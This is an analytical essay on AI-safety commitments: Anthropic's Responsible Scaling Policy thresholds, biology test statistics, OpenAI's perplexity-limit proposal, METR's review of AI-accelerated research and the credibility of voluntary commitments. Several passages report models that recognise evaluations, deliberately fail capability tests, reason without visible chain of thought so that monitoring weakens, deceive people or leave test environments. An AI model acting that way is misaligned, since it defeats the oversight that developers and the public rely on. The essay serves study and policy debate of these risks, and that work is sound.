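Biological weapons should be the sceptic's hardest case, because experts understand this danger fairly well and developers have spent years testing for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, keeps much the same threshold for known weapons as in 2025. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The model's effect is compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so the standard won't drift as better models become normal. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely.

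Finding an indicator has been much harder. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that once models began to pass the quick written tests, the results would not clearly show whether the models were dangerous.

Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results alone weren't strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

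A positive test result can be weak evidence that a model is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and 18 of those would test positive. Of the 80 safe models, 24 would also test positive. Only 18 of the 42 positive results, or 43%, would therefore come from dangerous models.

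A negative result is more informative. Of the 58 models that test negative, only two are dangerous, or about 3%.

The test becomes less useful as models learn more biology. If every dangerous model tests positive and 90% of safe ones do too, a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 22%.

Suppose that if the model is dangerous, safeguards would prevent a loss ten times as large as the burden of adopting them. They are then worth adopting whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, so at 43% the developer should act even though the model is probably safe. But a rival company or a legislature might want evidence that the model is more likely dangerous than not, and 43% falls short of that. Anthropic was in a similar position when it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution but could not make a strong case for others to do the same.

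More tests help only if they give wrong results for different reasons. A second positive result from an equally good and completely independent test would raise the probability from 43% to 69%. Two written biology tests are not independent, because a model that has learned the textbooks will do well on both.

Karnofsky hoped to get better evidence from "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that researchers could, in principle, run within about a year. For this threat, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass and still do little harm in the real world. But researchers would have no harder test to try, so Karnofsky thought the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Limit evals also help researchers design cheaper tests. Any ability needed to pass a limit eval is worth testing separately,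 because a model without it would fail the limit eval too.

Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Suppose that capability doubles every four months and a study takes six. When the study ends, the newest model is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the one studied. If the developer then needs four months to build safeguards, the gap grows to 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. To have safeguards ready when a model reaches the threshold, the developer would have to start the study when its newest model was at less than a fifth of that threshold. Real capabilities don't have a unit that doubles so neatly, but models would still improve during the study and the work on safeguards. A two-month study would cut the first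 gap to about 1.4, though probably by testing fewer people on shorter tasks.

A developer can use the results of a slow trial on an old model as a reason to add safeguards to a new one, but not as a reason to do without them. If the trial finds that the old model was dangerous, the new one almost certainly is too, but the new one may be dangerous even if the old one was safe.

### Choosing the number

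Even with a good indicator, somebody has to choose the value at which to act. The changelog in Anthropic's policy records several early choices that the company dropped in October 2024:

- **The autonomy trigger.** Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. It decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not need ASL-3. Reaching that level would now prompt more tests and faster preparation.
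- **The sixfold buffer.** Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large the gap between tests and danger should be.
- **Tests chosen in advance.** These could miss new risks or be too cautious, and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.
- **Testing every three months.** Anthropic extended the interval to six months because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

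The sceptic can fairly cite all of these as evidence. Anthropic said it had set the autonomy trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it later judged that trigger wrong.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic concedes more, stating that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It keeps the thresholds but gives up on specifying the indicator and its value. It now wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using whatever evidence works best, and accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Outsiders will also find an argument harder to check than a score.

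The sceptic's third premise is too strong. A vague or mistaken trigger can still start useful work, and its author can correct it before it is needed. OpenAI rewrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2025, more than a year before it applied the new version to Astra. The new version described the same kind of danger as the first, which had given the company a draft to improve.

### A precise number for an unknown danger

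In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a very different kind of trigger. It uses a model's perplexity, a precise number that measures how poorly the model predicts a piece of text, and isn't tied to any particular danger.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

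perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned from a huge amount of text, but before reinforcement learning.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November for using perplexity as a measure. He published the company's own figures, although they would help its competitors. He expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reached roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not know what they would be. "We may not be testing for them today," he wrote (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on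 common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wanted AI developers to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal describes the limits as "evolving", which Downes (2026) dismissed in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair if developers can move a limit whenever they reach it. Pachocki's version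 would be harder to evade, because developers would have to name both the first limit and the milestone beforehand.

A general limit can be set without the concept of each danger that the sceptic demands, just as a ship's captain can slow down in uncharted water without knowing where the rocks are.

Perplexity also has an advantage over the measure California's law relies on, the number of operations used in training. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, and an operation count misses those improvements. A METR researcher made this point in a reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric.

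Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's figures in return. He agreed that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A trigger based on loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

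Kaplan also thought developers could very easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weak. They still consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, which is close to what Anthropic's policy now recommends.

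Kaplan's remaining worry was that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. A model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

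Pachocki acknowledged another problem, which Larsen and colleagues list as the "unknown floor". No model, however capable, can predict all text perfectly, so perplexity can fall only so far, and nobody knows how far. A developer therefore can't tell whether a small fall is a minor gain or most of the improvement still available.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) found that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

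But a fall in perplexity can warn developers of at least one danger, that their oversight may be getting weaker. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models can do more work without writing down their reasoning as perplexity falls. Pachocki's suggested milestone, a successor to this kind of monitoring, fits this danger well. Changes to a model's design can also increase its ability to work without visible reasoning, so developers would still need to test for it directly.

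Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about but harder to measure. Larsen and colleagues also thought a perplexity limit would be good as one part of a wider system, though weaker than other proposals for slowing development. Pachocki had asked for other measurements as well, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

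### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may realise that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers may get fewer clues about what a model suspects.

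Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for preventing sabotage by AI models. It does not guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best. The institute's 96% figure also comes from tests of behaviour, so it is weak evidence of whether models hide dangerous knowledge in capability tests. But the possibility that they do makes a negative result less reliable. In the earlier example, a negative result left about a 3% chance that the model was dangerous. Suppose that half the dangerous models that would have tested positive now fail on purpose. The test would then catch only 45% of dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a negative result would rise to about 16%. That is above the 10% threshold at which safeguards were justified, so the developer would need them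 whatever the test result.

The Army planners' advice to choose signposts that are hard to fake applies here too. A developer might give more weight to what a model does in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But this evidence arrives later, and a model that can recognise a test may also detect monitoring.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of triggers covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Karnofsky did not claim his list was complete. He mentioned planning, coordination and the evasion of oversight as possible additions, but he had no tripwire for them and thought existing tests covered them only partly. The breakouts of 2026 involved a danger of this kind, which people had foreseen but no threshold in OpenAI's framework covered.

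One way to judge early triggers is to imagine what AI companies might have committed to in 2020. A company might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, at least in experiments. Some people argue that companies should therefore pause, as if they had made that promise, until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards. In their view, a model that looks dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it hasn't strictly met the condition.

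The exercise is a useful check on whether people have got used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. It also suggests that someone in 2020 could have named a serious danger years ahead. But anyone who writes a 2020 commitment today knows what has happened since, so they can choose conditions that still seem worrying.

Someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a worse trigger, such as a promise to pause when readers could no longer tell a model's news articles from human ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached that point the same year. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues found that people could identify its articles only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Few people now think that AI development should have stopped there.

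The imagined commitment also leaves the response blank. A pause that lasts until researchers agree on safeguards could end in a month or never.

Developers can write triggers that respond to surprises, even though they can't list unknown dangers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies when a model appears to cross a critical security boundary, whichever ability allowed it to do so. A company could also promise to pause and investigate whenever a model does something dangerous that the company's tests had indicated it could not do. This would work much like RAND's rule for reassessing a whole policy.

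### What developers can write early

| Kind of trigger | Example | Can a developer write it early? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | A model advises a novice as well as a weapons expert would | Yes, though the tests for it will change |
| Loss of reassurance | A model passes the easy tests, so they no longer rule out danger | Yes |
| Event | A model leaves its test environment without permission | Yes, but it may come too late |
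| General measure | Perplexity falls below an agreed figure | Yes, as a reason to stop and investigate |
| Exact test score | A model gets 80% on a particular biology test | Only for the next model or two |
| Hidden intention | A model would sabotage its successor if it had the chance | Not reliably, if models can recognise the tests |
| Capability with no precedent | Nobody can yet describe one | No |

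For severe harms, the most dependable trigger is probably loss of reassurance, meaning that tests can no longer rule out the danger. This trigger needs a concept of the danger and some easy tests, both of which can exist years in advance, but it doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous. It relies on negative results, which were much more informative than positive ones in the invented example. Anthropic used this reasoning for Claude Opus 4.

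This kind of trigger produces many false alarms. In the example, 42 models out of 100 would set it off, and 24 of those would be safe. Once nearly every new model passes the easy tests, the trigger can't distinguish between them, and the developer has to apply the safeguards to all its top models until someone finds a better test. That is acceptable if the safeguard is a classifier that costs a moderate amount to run. It is much harder to accept if the safeguard is a halt in development, because a developer that can't rule out danger may have no clear way to resume.

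## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2024 to 2026

Since October 2024, Anthropic has had a written threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the danger that could make all the others arrive sooner. Anthropic reworded the threshold several times and on 10 November 2026 declared it met, without naming a model that had met it.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Under version 2.0 of the RSP, the threshold was met if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic, or if AI caused "dramatic acceleration". This meant two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so dramatic acceleration required growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

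| Version | What met the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Automating a junior researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two conditions, as separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clearer definition of doubled progress |
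| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress plausibly due to automation |

Anthropic split the threshold in two in 2025, which made the requirements for each part clearer. A model that could replace a junior researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it would not pursue dangerous goals of its own. One that could dramatically accelerate research needed at least ASL-4 security. Both requirements stayed the same in version 2.2.

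Version 3.0 dropped the criterion of whether a model could do a junior researcher's work. This made it much easier to show that a model was below the threshold, since a model could do that work long before it could replace a large team. But it also removed the earlier of the two warnings. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

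Readers then told Anthropic that its wording about doubled progress could be clearer, and version 3.1 made it more precise. Under the current text, doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, so a survey in which staff report getting twice as much done isn't enough to establish whether progress has doubled.

Under version 3.4, the first way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

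The second way requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best extended run it has seen without such help. An extended run covers at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release can't set the baseline. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

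This test is more careful than the 2024 one but harder for outsiders to apply. It replaces a published number with a baseline that depends on Anthropic's internal records and on a guess about how fast the company's research would have gone without AI.

### Why double means 81

The policy uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a developer that has doubled its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

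In this example, AI would have to make algorithmic progress three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

### The February and August risk reports

Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.

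Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had not considered that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR asked for more leading indicators, which would show a change before it appeared in finished models.

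METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, the company again called the risk from automated research low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

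*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it "plausible" that the overall acceleration exceeded two. Readers of only the public version would not have known how close to two the company thought it was.

METR read both and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. One of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with the required 81-fold. The gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in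 any of these measurements. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This was not a finding that Anthropic had broken its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. METR also calls it an "early warning threshold", which makes it a trigger in the sense used here, and a company has little reason to argue over whether it has reached a trigger or is still 3% short.

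### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

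METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. After October 2025, that score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, the ends of that interval correspond to growth of 27-fold and about 470-fold a year. Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

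Including models from every developer brought the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

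METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. The policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. The new pace is only 1.6 times that, so on this rough calculation the company falls short. With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet the threshold, which is still within METR's interval.

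Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

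These terms were still better than those for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The day after the assessment appeared, she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. As she reads the policy, the threshold depends on whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. METR's answer to both questions was roughly yes.

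She also worked out how much more research labour a doubling would require. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms, which must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power to test their ideas. If the two inputs matter equally, and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the researchers' effective labour must increase by the square of the acceleration, to 4 to 9 times as much.

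Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated that the necessary speedup was perhaps 10 times, but called the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

The match is interesting but proves little. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on staff's accounts of their own AI use, and the objection applies equally when those accounts suggest danger. The calculation is more useful as a check on common sense. If researchers were getting only twice as much done, the threshold would be a long way off.

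### Three versions of a prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. US law requires a company doing this to tell investors about the risks, and Anthropic's threshold was one of them. Zinner compared three versions of the passage about the threshold.

**26 October.** Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

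In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened. The new text was easy to miss because the same amendment disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) led with the loss.

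On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. Together they show that the threshold had changed since 2024, when Anthropic could apply it by looking only at what a model was able to do. By 2026 it also had to judge how fast the company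 was moving, which no test of a single model can measure.

METR's assessment ended on 29 October and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, so the company probably knew METR's conclusions when it amended the prospectus. It is unclear whether they changed the company's view. Investors can also sue a company that omits an important fact from its prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to be candid that it never had under its own policy.

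### The trouble with waiting for results

In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A test score can't rise until the company has done the research, trained the model and tested it. It then takes several more models to tell a faster trend from a lucky result.

If that takes six months and the pace of progress has doubled, the company will make what used to be a year's progress in the meantime. Slow laboratory trials of biological risk have the same problem.

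Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Forecasts are the obvious remedy, and Anthropic's threshold has allowed them since 2024, when it included "projected" acceleration. London's planners also acted on forecasts when they moved the deadline for the upstream walls before closures of the Thames Barrier had increased. But the Environment Agency published the sea-level projections behind its decision, whereas Anthropic redacted material from METR's assessment, including its forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

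The word "expect" is also vague, because the policy does not say by what date the doubling must arrive or how probable it must be. Someone who was fairly sure in 2024 that AI would double the pace of research by 2030 could have said that Anthropic had already met the condition, while someone who wants near-certainty could say that it still has not. Relying on a forecast lets a company act early, but without a set date and probability, the company can also choose when to say the condition has been met.

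### What the declaration required

Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do about automated research:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" projects to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, and test whether its methods would catch a model with hidden problems
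- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer

These measures are sensible, but the declaration did not trigger them. For example, Anthropic had already launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. The policy also does not require a pause.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are much stricter. A developer should show that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable state hackers. The developer should also be able to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from bypassing its internal rules. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. In 2025,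 the same finding would have required at least ASL-4 security.

One firm duty does depend on the threshold. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. However, a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on future models, and it had just said that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. Read literally, the policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold without yet having to arrange the review.

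Anthropic may not take that view. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement on its website. On 17 November Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, worth roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. The six-week delay to its latest model followed on 30 November, but Amodei did not cite this threshold as the reason.

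### Who decides

Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold. METR could examine the evidence and publish a different opinion, but it could not declare the threshold met.

Anthropic has a large interest in the result of its own assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. That gives Anthropic a reason to avoid any finding that would slow the work. But in a prospectus it may have the opposite incentive, because a warning that research is speeding up dramatically is also good news for people buying shares. These motives don't show that the declaration was wrong, but they are reasons to want someone else to check the forecasts.

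### Did the trigger work?

There is a fair case that the threshold worked as an early warning. Anthropic described the danger two years ahead, and its first definition already contained the idea of two years of progress in one year. The written condition gave METR something definite to investigate and a number to dispute. Anthropic then declared the threshold met before it thought any single model had reached it, though it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain.

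The case against Anthropic's approach is that the warning came late and led to little action. If METR's less favourable reading is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July but declared it almost four months later, and in between told the public that the acceleration factor was below two. At double speed, four months of research produces eight months of ordinary progress. By then, the company had also removed a lower threshold that might have triggered a warning earlier, and had replaced a required security standard with plans it was already carrying out.

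On detection, the evidence fits the first reading better. Four months is a reasonable delay for a quantity this hard to measure, and the July crossing is only plausible. On the response, the critics have the stronger case. Anthropic met its threshold and told investors that it was still working out what that meant, whereas a river town whose gauge reached 3.7 metres would know that the crew had to start work that day.

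## When developers may change their own commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the consequences of meeting its research threshold, as its own rules allowed. It could therefore declare the threshold met that November without having to pause or tighten its security. For half a century, economists have studied how much a promise is worth when its maker can take it back.

### Worth making but not worth keeping

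In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't protect any houses there. But if people build anyway, the government will find it better to put up levees than to let the houses flood. People can foresee this, so they build.

The plan was the best available when the government announced it, but not once people had built the houses, even though nothing unexpected had happened. Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred rules to case-by-case decisions, even those made by wise and well-meaning officials. They wanted rules to be slow to change, and suggested that new economic policy rules might take effect only after two years.

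An AI company can face the same problem. Suppose it promises to stop training if it can't make a dangerous model safe. If people believe the promise, the company gains trust from recruits, customers and regulators, which is worth 30 to it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to stop and lose 100. The promise is worth making, because 30 − (0.2 × 100) = 10. But if the danger appears, the company already has the 30. It would lose 100 by stopping and, say, 40 in reputation by breaking its word, so it breaks its word, and anyone who works this out beforehand won't believe the promise.

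The same 40 would be enough to make the company keep a less expensive promise, such as installing a safeguard that costs 25. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at a cost it called reasonable, then dropped a pause commitment it expected to be far more expensive to keep.

Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even if the planner foresees everything, and AI developers foresee much less. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract covering every circumstance, so it matters who decides in the cases it doesn't cover. Someone who has spent money relying on a deal can lose out if the other side reopens it.

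A voluntary safety framework is an extreme case, because the company makes all the later decisions. An employee who took a job or a critic who dropped an objection because of the framework has no vote on changing it.

But a promise that nobody can break is dangerous when circumstances change. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) showed that a government does best if it faces some penalty for overruling its central bank, but not a prohibitive one. The government then resists small temptations but can still act in an emergency.

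### What makes a commitment credible

For a commitment to be credible, breaking it must be worse for the company than keeping it. It also helps if an outsider judges whether the company has kept its word, and if the company can't rewrite the commitment just before it applies. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is fairly weak on all three counts.

The main consequence of missing a goal is embarrassment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects leaders to be annoyed and performance reviews to reflect the failure. He concedes that these are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models.

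Anthropic also judges itself, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

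Anthropic must publish any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore get no advance notice, and they got none for version 3.0, which Anthropic announced the day it took effect. The process inside the company was much slower. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, so he denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. The slow process probably prevents hasty changes, but the people who control it also lead the company that a pause would hurt.

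### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards for future models are now mostly recommendations. GovAI says that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals did not adopt similar ones, and now starts from looser safeguards, which it will tighten if its rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

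Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its commitments besides the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. Its test results were too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

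In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the expected security standard by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it amounted to a pause. He thought some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity.

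Some people who support one developer pausing alone hope that the pause would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expected the opposite effect while the evidence remained ambiguous, because Anthropic would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He compared the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to offer a draw. He still thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doubts he could turn them into a reliable rule.

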